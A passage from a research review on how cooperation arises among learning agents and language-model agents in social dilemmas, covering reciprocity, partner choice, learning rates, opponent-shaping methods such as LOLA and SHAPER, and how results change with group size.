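Players can avoid much of this difficulty if they can punish a defector without withdrawing from the pool. Suppose each of Eve's four partners can pay 1 coin to take 3 coins from her. If all four do, she loses the 12 coins she gained by free-riding, and each partner still comes out 1 coin ahead. She would have earned 5 coins by contributing, so free-riding leaves her worse off.

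Leaving the punishment to others saves a coin, which creates a new temptation to free-ride. However, *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) argues that punishing costs little when defectors are rare, because there is hardly anyone to punish. The net cost of contributing to the pool doesn't shrink as defectors become rarer. The later work on hunter-gatherers also concludes that punishing defectors explains widespread cooperation better than conditional cooperation does.

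Separate relationships between pairs of players can also sustain cooperation in a group. *The role of reciprocity* (2012), a blog post, objects to the 1988 model because most reciprocity in large groups is between two people who know each other. The ring experiment by Hauser and colleagues supports this, since low contributors gave more to the pool after both neighbours had defected against them in the pair games.

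That experiment also showed that this only works if players know who contributed. Reputation can provide this information about people a player has rarely met, and the information doesn't have to be detailed. Murase and Baek point to an experiment in which people judged their co-players mainly by their last action and how often they had defected.

Remembering each partner still becomes harder as the number of partners grows. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, people played a prisoner's dilemma with one member of a changing group at a time. They copied that partner's previous choice 70 per cent of the time overall, but less often in larger groups, but cooperation increased with group size. Players regularly had the chance to exclude a partner from their group, so the risk of exclusion may have kept them cooperating even as they reciprocated less.

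## Populations of learners that meet in pairs

Reciprocity is hard in a group because an agent has to respond to everyone with a single move. This problem disappears when agents play two-player games with changing partners. Having more agents can even improve the outcome, because selfish learners that end up defecting against a fixed partner can learn to cooperate if they keep meeting new ones.

### Fixed and changing partners

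McAvoy and colleagues compared two ways of pairing 1,000 selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each learner starts with a random memory-one strategy and adjusts it slightly in its own favour after each long game. The learners either stay in 500 fixed pairs or get new random partners after each adjustment.

In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate. With random partners, it also fell at first, but then climbed within 100,000 adjustments per learner to about 3, which means everyone was cooperating. This took about ten times as long when the starting probabilities were spread evenly instead of concentrated near 0 and 1. Random partners also helped learners that tried small random changes and kept the ones that raised their payoff, although some of these populations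 did not reach full cooperation.

The learners can also do better than mutual cooperation. In a version of the game with payoffs 3, −1, 9 and 0, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 4 each, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Most fixed pairs ended up defecting, but learners with enough different partners learned to take turns.

### When it pays to cooperate more

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a rule that helps explain these results. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b > c. Players use *reactive* strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. If Ben cooperates with probability p after Ada cooperates and with probability q after she defects, then q is his *forgiveness* and r = p − q is his *reciprocity*.

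If Ada cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds of a long game, Ben cooperates in a fraction q + rx. Ada's average payoff is therefore

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

This increases with x only if r is larger than c/b. When the benefit is twice the cost, for example, Ada gains by cooperating more only if Ben's reciprocity is above 1/2. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1. Always cooperating and always defecting both have a reciprocity of 0, so a selfish learner who meets either kind of partner learns to defect.

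With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the threshold changes during learning because how much a player loses by cooperating depends on what the partner does. When both players mostly defect, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and a partner's cooperation raises it by 4, so the threshold is 1/4. When both mostly cooperate, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 and a partner's defection lowers it by 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

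In McAvoy and colleagues' populations, most of the random starting strategies don't reciprocate enough, so the learners become less cooperative at first. But some stay close to tit-for-tat, which gives their partners a reason to cooperate more. The learners near tit-for-tat also gain by becoming more cooperative and forgiving, which spreads cooperation further. Forgiveness can't rise much above 1/3, though, because reciprocity would then fall below 2/3 and learners would again gain by exploiting others.

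A fixed pair can't get this kind of outside help. Two players who start as unconditional cooperators learn to exploit each other and end up defecting, while two who start with tit-for-tat keep cooperating.

### Where changing partners doesn't help

A population has to start with some reciprocity, because changing partners makes no difference if everybody always defects. Groups also have to be large enough. When McAvoy and colleagues divided their learners into separate groups, small groups of more than two didn't reliably reach the best outcome, and there was no simple rule for how large a group had to be.

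Some payoffs make cooperation too hard to start. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3, learners did not reach the best outcome efficiently with either fixed or changing partners. When both players mostly defect in this game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3, while a partner's cooperation raises it by only 2. The threshold for reciprocity is therefore 3/2, which is above the highest value reciprocity can take.

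In other games, changing partners leaves learners worse off. In the battle of the sexes, two players each decide whether to insist on their own preference or yield. A player gets 3 for insisting when the partner yields and 2 for yielding when the partner insists. If both insist, each gets 1, and if both yield, each gets 0. Fixed pairs soon settled who would yield and came close to the best possible average of 2.5. Learners who kept changing partners had trouble settling this, because a learner used to insisting often met another who insisted.

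### Equal and varied learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random reactive strategies in a game where b is twice c. Each learner played all the others, and then all learners adjusted their strategies at once, each in the direction that would most increase its average payoff. When all learners had the same learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives half of all defections. This earned the learners almost as much as full cooperation would.

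Both populations start out the same way. Only one in eight random strategies has a reciprocity above 1/2, so learners reduce their cooperation until they no longer forgive defections. What happens next depends on how likely they still are to return cooperation.

Slow learners matter here because they change little while the fast ones turn into defectors. By the time the slow learners have moved far, their partners hardly ever cooperate, so their response to cooperation barely affects their payoffs. They therefore lose their forgiveness but keep returning cooperation, which makes some of them close to tit-for-tat players. Against a population of pure defectors, a learner's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its probability of returning cooperation. The factor is exactly 999 because the model keeps every probability between 0.001 and 0.999. Reducing everyone's learning rate equally wouldn't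 have this effect, since it would mostly slow the whole process down.

A small number of these players can be enough, because strong reciprocators have a large effect on each other. When nobody forgives, a partner with reciprocity s changes the cooperation of a learner with reciprocity r by an amount proportional to

(bs − c)(1 + s)/(1 − rs)².

With b = 1 and c = 1/2, if a learner and its partner both have a reciprocity of 0.9, the partner's influence on the learner outweighs that of 42 pure defectors, but if both have a reciprocity of 0.6, it doesn't outweigh that of even one. When forgiveness ran out, the population with equal learning rates had a higher average probability of returning cooperation, but its strongest reciprocators were weaker.

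Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether this stage decides the outcome by changing the learning rates when forgiveness had run out. Learners who started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a low common rate, and those who started with equal rates still ended up defecting after switching to varied ones.

In the populations that recover, the strong reciprocators become more forgiving and the defectors gradually follow them. This stops when forgiveness reaches about 1/2. Everyone's reciprocity is then c/b, so the br − c in Ada's payoff is zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy.

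### What Wolfe and Plotkin prove

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if reciprocity is low enough when forgiveness runs out, everyone ends up defecting, whatever their learning rates. They also give a condition under which everyone moves to tit-for-tat, but it assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, and real learners would start forgiving again on the way. Neither condition held in either simulated population when forgiveness ran out, but the condition for defection held in the equal-rate population by step 1,900.

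The evidence that varied learning rates lead to generous tit-for-tat therefore comes from simulations. Even in simulations, the last part of the process is very slow. After 25,000 steps, one learner was still exploiting the rest. A longer simulation with a sample of 125 learners came close to generous tit-for-tat but did not reach it. Wolfe and Plotkin conjecture that the same two outcomes occur in an infinite population that learns in infinitely small steps.

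Varied learning rates also seem to help cooperation survive disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin started with populations playing generous tit-for-tat and made small random changes to the strategies of a random share of the learners. Populations with varied rates recovered in all 500 trials, while those with equal rates recovered in none of their 500. They also proved that if all learners have the same, sufficiently small learning rate and shift together to a strategy with a reciprocity below c/b, they can never return.

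Variation in learning rates matters most when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation is intermediate. The more the rates vary, the lower this ratio can be with agents still cooperating, but below some ratio no amount of variation is enough. The boundary between cooperation and defection was sharp in populations of 1,000, but in populations of ten the outcome often depended on which strategies the agents happened to start with.

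### Why equal learning rates led to different outcomes

McAvoy and colleagues' learners all had the same learning rate and still learned to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this to the learners meeting one random partner at a time. Each encounter pushes such a learner in a different direction, whereas a learner who plays everybody responds only to the average.

There is some evidence for this explanation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each adjustment, learners with equal rates also ended up near generous tit-for-tat. Randomness wasn't enough for isolated pairs, since 98.9 per cent of them still ended up defecting. (Some pairs do benefit from chance, as Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found for two learners who use a different rule and remember one round.)

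But neither averaging over random encounters nor using simpler strategies can explain the defection by itself. McAvoy and colleagues also modelled an infinite population in which learners with equal learning rates follow the average of the adjustments they would make against all possible partners. These learners used reactive strategies, as Wolfe and Plotkin's did, yet their average payoff came close to 3.

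At least three other differences could matter:

- When most learners defect, cooperating more pays against partners with a reciprocity above 1/4 in McAvoy and colleagues' game, but only above 1/2 in Wolfe and Plotkin's. This is probably important, since Wolfe and Plotkin also found more cooperation when the benefit was larger relative to the cost.
- McAvoy and colleagues' infinite population started with more learners near tit-for-tat. About 4 per cent returned cooperation more than 90 per cent of the time and forgave less than 10 per cent of defections, compared with 1 per cent in Wolfe and Plotkin's population.
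- Probabilities can't go below zero, and McAvoy and colleagues apply this limit to each encounter before averaging. Meeting another defector therefore can't push a pure defector any lower, while meeting a reciprocator can still push it up. Wolfe and Plotkin average first, so the defectors can cancel out the reciprocators.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. A simple first test would be to run Wolfe and Plotkin's model with the other study's payoffs and starting strategies.

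### Leaving uncooperative partners

Changing partners is not enough to produce cooperation if learners can't respond to what their partners do. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied learners that each have a single probability of cooperating, regardless of what happened before. They proved that the average course of learning leads to defection both when partners always stay together and when they always switch.

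Cooperation can grow if pairs stay together only after both have cooperated. In a game of two rounds, it initially pays to cooperate more if

b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population) > 2c.

A partner who has just cooperated is more likely than a random stranger to cooperate next time, so it can be worth cooperating to keep that partner. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, the variance in their probabilities of cooperating is zero and a stranger is just as good. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, cooperating to keep a partner is worthwhile if the variance is above 0.067. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, which is high enough.

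The opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only after both have defected, gives the same condition because it keeps defectors paired with each other. Neither rule made everybody cooperate. In simulations, the populations split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one.

### Networks and information about partners

More partners can also make cooperation harder. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learners on networks and let each play with randomly chosen neighbours. Each learner had its own neural network and saw only its current opponent's last move. When each pair of learners had more than a 20 per cent chance of being linked, which gives each learner about six or more neighbours, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Learners cooperated more on sparser networks.

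This is compatible with McAvoy and colleagues' results. Their learners play about 10,000 rounds with a partner before moving on, so the partner has plenty of time to reward cooperation. Son and colleagues' learners may face a new opponent after every move. With more neighbours, the next opponent is more likely to have a different strategy. Son and colleagues compare this effect to caring less about the future.

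They also found more defection in networks with shorter paths between learners, even when the average number of neighbours stayed at four. They suggest that defection spreads faster in such networks. But they shortened the paths by rewiring links at random, which also breaks up groups of learners who share neighbours, so path length may not be the cause.

Weng and Lee (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their 900 agents cooperated about equally often on a grid and on a random network with four neighbours each, although paths between agents are much shorter on the random network. Cooperation was low only on small-world networks, which combine local links with a few long-distance ones. But all their agents share one neural network, so the results may not apply to agents that learn separately. Weng and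 Lee also write in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, which doesn't match these results.

Son and colleagues then let learners choose their partners from the whole population. This led to widespread cooperation when learners saw only each other's past moves. When they also knew who their opponent was but saw only one past move, both learners cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of interactions. In that case, a defector only has to learn how to exploit the partner it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately how to deal with each defector that selects it. When learners saw five or ten past moves, knowing the opponent's identity no longer made a significant difference.

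Information about opponents also undermined cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Agents learned to cooperate when they trained against a mixture of other learners and random memory-one strategies and had to infer each opponent's type from its moves. They ended up defecting if they were told the opponent's type at the start, or if they trained only against one other learner.

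## Learners that try to influence how others learn

The naive learners in the previous section adjust as if their partners' strategies were fixed. In *opponent shaping*, an agent instead chooses its strategy partly to influence what the others learn. This can turn mutual defection between two learners into cooperation, but it works less well when one agent has to influence several others.

### Anticipating the other player's next step

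Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Suppose lists of numbers θ_A and θ_B describe Ada's and Ben's strategies, and V_A and V_B are their average payoffs. A naive learner changes its own numbers in the direction that most increases its payoff. LOLA looks one step further ahead and increases the payoff that Ada would get after Ben has taken a naive step of his own. Her update is

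change in θ_A = δ × [∇_A V_A + η × (∇_B V_A) · (∇_A ∇_B V_B)],

where ∇_A and ∇_B are rates of change with respect to each player's numbers, and δ and η are Ada's and Ben's learning rates. The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇_B V_A is the effect of Ben's strategy on Ada's payoff, and ∇_A ∇_B V_B is the effect of Ada's strategy on the direction of Ben's next step.

For example, let cooperating cost 1 and give the other player 2. Ben cooperates with probability x, whatever Ada does. Ada has forgiveness q and reciprocity r, so she cooperates in a fraction q + rx of the rounds. Then

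V_A = 2x − (q + rx),

V_B = 2(q + rx) − x.

Ben's next step is η(2r − 1), so he learns to cooperate more if r is above 1/2. The ordinary gradient lowers both q and r, because cooperating lowers Ada's payoff by 1. The second term raises r at a rate of 2η(2 − r) but doesn't affect q, since forgiveness doesn't change Ben's incentive. If x and r are both 1/2, the two effects on r are −1/2 and 3η, so if η is above 1/6, Ada becomes more reciprocal as well as less forgiving, which moves her towards tit-for-tat.

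Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Each player also had a reason to adopt LOLA, because it scored higher than naive learning against either kind of opponent. The score was −1.28 instead of −1.99 against a naive learner, and −1.04 instead of −1.54 against a LOLA agent.

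LOLA requires the other player's payoffs and strategy, or at least an estimate of the strategy. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins of two colours, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's strategies, but only about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

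Foerster and colleagues note that the derivation works for any number of agents. The second term then becomes a sum over all co-players. But all their experiments have two players.

### Learning over many episodes

Later methods learn by trial and error how a co-player reacts over a longer period. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SHAPER. It trains in *trials*, each containing many episodes of the game. The co-player learns after every episode, but SHAPER updates its neural network only after the whole trial, to increase its total payoff over all episodes. It can therefore learn to accept losses early in a trial if they lead the co-player to behave in ways that increase SHAPER's payoff later.

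SHAPER needs memory within an episode to reward and punish the co-player, and memory across episodes to track how the co-player is changing. It doesn't require access to the co-player's payoffs or learning rule.

Shaping can benefit both players or benefit one at the other's expense. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player earned 21.5, while two naive learners trained together earned 5.6 each. But in the Coin Game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its co-player lost 3.4.

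A newer method, DUOS, gives clearer evidence that shaping works through the other player's learning. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce the agent's learning rule. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds with DUOS, which cooperated in only 16 per cent. When DUOS played its final strategy from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated in 14 per cent, so DUOS had to change its strategy gradually to lead the learner into cooperating. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS only in two-player games.

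### Three to five players

Souly and colleagues extended SHAPER to larger groups and compared it with LOLA and naive learning in four games, each with three, four and five players:

| Game | Cooperators needed | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No threshold | Cooperating costs 1 and gives every other player 2 |
| Snowdrift | One | Those who clear the road share a fixed cost, and everyone benefits |
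| Tragedy of the commons | 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5 | Contributing costs 3, and everyone gets 5 if enough players contribute |
| Stag hunt | A majority | Hunting costs 3, and a successful hunt pays everyone 6 times the share of players who hunted |

Each trial had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each. The naive learners were neural networks that updated after each episode. Souly and colleagues trained the shapers with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants and builds on the most successful ones. They ran each experiment only five times.

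With three players, a single SHAPER exploited its naive co-players in every game. It had mixed success in larger groups and was least successful in the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, where players benefit from cooperating only if a majority cooperates. Both shaping methods also lost their advantage over naive learning in total payoff as the number of players grew.

The paper is inconsistent about which kind of method does better. According to its abstract, "model-based" methods, which predict the co-player's update as LOLA does, improve on naive learning. But according to the main text, "model-free" methods such as SHAPER do better with more players. The results support the main text, since SHAPER outperformed LOLA in most games.

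Adding players doesn't always make cooperation harder to find. In the tragedy of the commons, both the four-player and the five-player game need three contributors. If everyone chooses at random, at least three players contribute 31 per cent of the time in the four-player game and 50 per cent in the five-player game. Souly and colleagues conclude that learners can discover the good outcome more easily in the larger group.

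But that doesn't give a naive learner more reason to contribute. Its contribution makes a difference only if exactly two others contribute, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time in both games. By contributing, it therefore gains an average of 5 × 0.375, or about 1.9, and gives up 3. Naive learners who start at random will learn to contribute less in either game unless something changes their incentives.

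### Why influence weakens

In the prisoner's dilemma above, Ada's cooperation is worth 2 to each co-player regardless of group size. Her influence still weakens as the group grows, because she must respond to everyone with the same move.

Suppose Ada's probability of cooperating rises by r_B when Ben cooperates, by r_C when Cal does, and so on. These increases can add up to at most 1, since a probability can't exceed 1. When Ben cooperates, he gains 2r_B through Ada's response and loses 1, so he learns to cooperate more only if r_B is above 1/2. The same goes for every other naive learner. Ada can therefore give only one of them a reason to cooperate, and the rest can free-ride. If she responds equally to all four co-players in a five-player game, they still learn to defect, but half as fast as if she ignored them.

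She could instead cooperate only when everyone else did. Ben's move then matters only when all the other learners cooperate, so each of them has to cooperate more than 50 per cent of the time with three players, 71 per cent with four and 79 per cent with five. Learners who start by choosing at random fall short in groups of four or more. The calculation leaves out strategies that change over time, which SHAPER can learn, but the same difficulty limits what one player can enforce in a group.

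The LOLA update doesn't solve this problem. It adds up the benefits of influencing each co-player, so it pushes towards reciprocity about as strongly in larger groups, even when that reciprocity is spread across too many players to make anyone cooperate.

### Several shapers in one game

Adding more shapers helped in some of Souly and colleagues' games and hurt in others. In snowdrift, where one cooperator is enough for everyone to benefit, total payoffs rose with the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. With more shapers than that, payoffs fell because the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

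In the three-player versions of the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt, two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. This makes sense in the tragedy of the commons, because the naive learner's contribution then always decides the outcome, and the learner gives up 3 to gain 5. With four players and the same two shapers, both naive learners would have to contribute. If each does so half the time, the other can expect to gain only 2.5 from contributing, less than the 3 it gives up. Souly and colleagues found that coordination did fail with more players or more shapers.

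The shapers also trained in fixed groups that evolved together, which favoured coordination. They never played with shapers from other groups, so these results don't show how well they would do with unfamiliar ones.

Shapers can also interfere with each other when they wrongly assume that others are naive learners. LOLA makes this assumption about its opponent even when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. In a larger group, each additional shaper makes more of these assumptions wrong. Correcting the assumption doesn't necessarily help. In Foerster and colleagues' two-player tests, a LOLA agent that correctly assumed its opponent used LOLA earned less than an ordinary LOLA agent.

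Methods that learn from experience have a similar weakness if they train only with naive learners. In Lee and colleagues' version of chicken, SHAPER had the lowest payoff of any method when playing a copy of itself, probably because it had learned to go straight and rely on the other player to swerve. DUOS spent 40 per cent of its initial training playing against itself, and two copies cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. So training can reduce interference between two shapers, but this hasn't been shown for larger groups of independently trained shapers.

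### Newer tests with up to ten agents

*Advantage Alignment* is a simpler method that researchers have used with larger groups. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent expected on average in that situation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace each agent's advantage with

own advantage now + β × (own past advantages) × (others' advantages now),

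leaving out the discounting of distant rounds. If the game has gone well for an agent so far, the extra term favours actions that help the others. If it has gone badly, it favours actions that hurt them. With two players, this leads to something close to tit-for-tat. With more, the formula adds up the others' advantages and multiplies them all by the same record of past results, so it doesn't single out whoever caused a bad result.

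Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a greedy agent's score, while the best alternative method scored 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs. Because all strategies were fixed during the test, it shows that the copies could preserve the apples despite the two greedy agents, but not whether they could change what those agents learned.

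*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Agents in the original simulation had little to gain from cooperating, so the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Total wealth stayed high as they increased the number of agents to ten. Agents trained to maximise everyone's combined payoff did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors.

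But all agents in this simulation used Advantage Alignment, and all companies shared one neural network, as did all investors. So the result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that a single shaper struggles among naive learners.

The success may also not come entirely from shaping. Duque and colleagues point out that early in training, agents' expectations lag behind their improving results. Their past advantages therefore tend to be positive, so the extra term makes them favour each other's payoffs. This early bias towards cooperation would help even if no agent influenced another's learning.

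In still larger groups, an agent could try to influence the average of the others instead of each one separately. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) combines this mean-field approach with a method for influencing the strategies the others eventually settle on, and reports that it improves performance in large groups.

### Language models and learning within a game

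Shaping also works between small language models, at least in pairs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted SHAPER's approach to Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters. Each shaping trial paired one shaper with one naive learner for five episodes of 20 rounds, and the naive learner updated after each episode. The shaper saw the last moves and a running count of earlier outcomes as text. When both models were naive, they learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A shaper learned to exploit a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies, and led it towards cooperation in the stag hunt.

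*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. The update is again written for two agents.

Weis and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate after training with varied partners, removed the separate roles of shaper and naive learner. Their agents learn *in context*, which means that they adapt to a partner during a game without any change to their neural networks. Weis and colleagues trace the route to cooperation in three stages:

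1. Agents that train against many different fixed strategies learn to work out a new partner's strategy during a 100-round game and respond to it.
2. This makes them exploitable. When a new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent, it learned to extort it, by leading it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the payoff.
3. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

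These experiments all used two-player games and were repeated ten times. The first stage might carry over to larger groups, although an agent would have to infer several strategies at once. The third stage is more doubtful, because two players facing the same extortioner may still gain by defecting on each other.

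## Language-model agents in social dilemmas of different group sizes

A language model can play any game that a prompt can describe, so researchers can put the same model in a pair or a larger group without retraining it. This should make it easy to compare group sizes, but few experiments do so, and those that do usually change the incentives at the same time.

### Strategies for groups of 4 to 256

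Willis and colleagues used three small models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model the rules of a game, and the model described a strategy in words and then turned the description into code. In half of the prompts, they asked for a "collective" strategy or used a synonym such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for a "selfish" one. This produced 9,216 strategies, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game. The prompts gave the rules for any number of players, and the code can look up the group size, so the same strategies could play in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

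The three games each last 20 rounds:

- **Public goods game.** The multiplier k is 2.
- **Collective risk.** Each player can pay 1, and everyone gets 2 if at least half of the players pay.
- **Common resource.** Each of the n players takes either 1/n of the stock or half that amount. If R is left over from a full stock of K, it grows to R + 2R(1 − R/K) by the next round. A full stock recovers completely if everyone holds back, but is gone for good if everyone takes the larger amount. What is left can at most triple between rounds, so the stock shrinks towards zero if fewer than two thirds of the players keep holding back.

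In the self-play test, Willis and colleagues mixed a model's collective and selfish strategies in every possible proportion and ran 200 random groups for each mixture. They measured welfare, the group's total payoff, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best). In the public goods game, this welfare score equals the percentage of moves that were contributions.

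In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when only about 40 per cent of the strategies were collective. Gemini's groups did well even when all the strategies were selfish, apparently because many of its selfish strategies start by contributing. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half of the strategies were collective, since only half of the players need to contribute.

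Gemini's strategies for the common resource show that tests on small groups can mislead. In groups of four, they achieved good welfare in every mixture. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50 per cent even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size. A developer who tested only groups of four would probably have preferred Gemini.

### Copying successful users

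Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose one of the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, the users' assistants play in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user and copies that user's combination with probability

1/(1 + exp(own payoff − other's payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This is fairly weak selection, because a user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest only 73 per cent of the time. But it continues for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. At the end, the populations looked like this:

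| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24 per cent that a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes.

This is partly because small groups differ more from each other. If 40 per cent of users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has three collective partners about 6 per cent of the time. Such groups do well, so others copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance of having only collective partners is about 1 in 10^25. Nearly all groups of that size have the same mixture, and the selfish users in them earn more than the collective ones.

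The incentives also change with group size. With the multiplier fixed at 2, a contributor to the public good gets back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, if everyone else contributes half the time, one more contribution decides the outcome 37.5 per cent of the time with four players and 10 per cent with 64. A contribution of 1 therefore returns 0.75 on average in the small group and 0.2 in the large one. If everyone else always takes the smaller amount from the common resource, a player who always takes the larger amount earns 15 per cent more in a group of four and 97 per cent more in a group of 64. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more players from that of a stronger incentive not to cooperate.

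The gap between the group sizes remained when the imitation rule changed. When payoff differences counted four times as much, welfare in the public goods game was 49 per cent in groups of 4 and 1 per cent in groups of 64. When they counted a quarter as much, welfare was 71 per cent in groups of 4 and 19 per cent in groups of 64.

The experiments have other limits. The strategies can react to earlier rounds, but the models can't revise them after seeing how they perform. Players see only totals, not individual moves. The smallest groups have four players, so there is no two-player result for comparison.

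### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested two-player and three-player games with the same models. They told six models to maximise their own points, and ran every combination of models in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns
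- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and gain by slightly undercutting each other
- a three-player public goods game with k = 1.5

They then added one of four mechanisms. With *repetition*, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, players get new partners each round and see their recent records. A fuller version also shows who those partners had played with and how those players had behaved. With *mediation*, players can let a mediator choose their moves, which it does based on who else has delegated to it. With *contracts*, players agree on binding payments that depend on their moves. The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on which one to use.

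In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Repetition | 77 | 89 | 36 | 33 |
| Reputation | 41 | 67 | 4 | 17 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 43 | 2 | 10 |
| Mediation | 83 | 81 | 67 | 47 |
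| Contracts | 84 | 78 | 71 | 88 |

Repetition increased cooperation much less in the three-player public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In theory, it should work equally well in both, because permanent punishment can sustain cooperation in either game when the probability of another round is at least 1/2. The third player can't be the whole explanation, because the models did almost as badly in the traveller's dilemma, which has two players and a threshold of only 1/4.

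The mixture of models probably matters too. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of both the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. If half the models start by cooperating, a cooperator faces only cooperators half the time in a pair but a quarter of the time in a group of three. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection, with higher-earning models becoming more common, the score for repetition in the public goods game rose from 33 to 99, so the low score doesn't mean that three models can't sustain cooperation. Selection had the opposite effect in the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues studied.

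Mediation also lost much of its effect with three players, but contracts did not. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates fails if a single player declines, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't delegate consistently. A contract can pay cooperators enough that cooperating is best whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have done this if they had taken effect.

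### Adding a third player to a two-player test

FAIRGAME is a piece of software that runs language models through simple games, and researchers had mainly used it for two players. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, extended it to a three-player public goods game. They had to change three things:

1. A formula that calculates everyone's payoff from all three moves replaced the two-by-two payoff table.
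2. The history now records the moves and payoffs of the whole group in each round, where it used to record the outcome for one pair.
3. New prompts explain the group's incentives with worked examples and show each agent the full group history.

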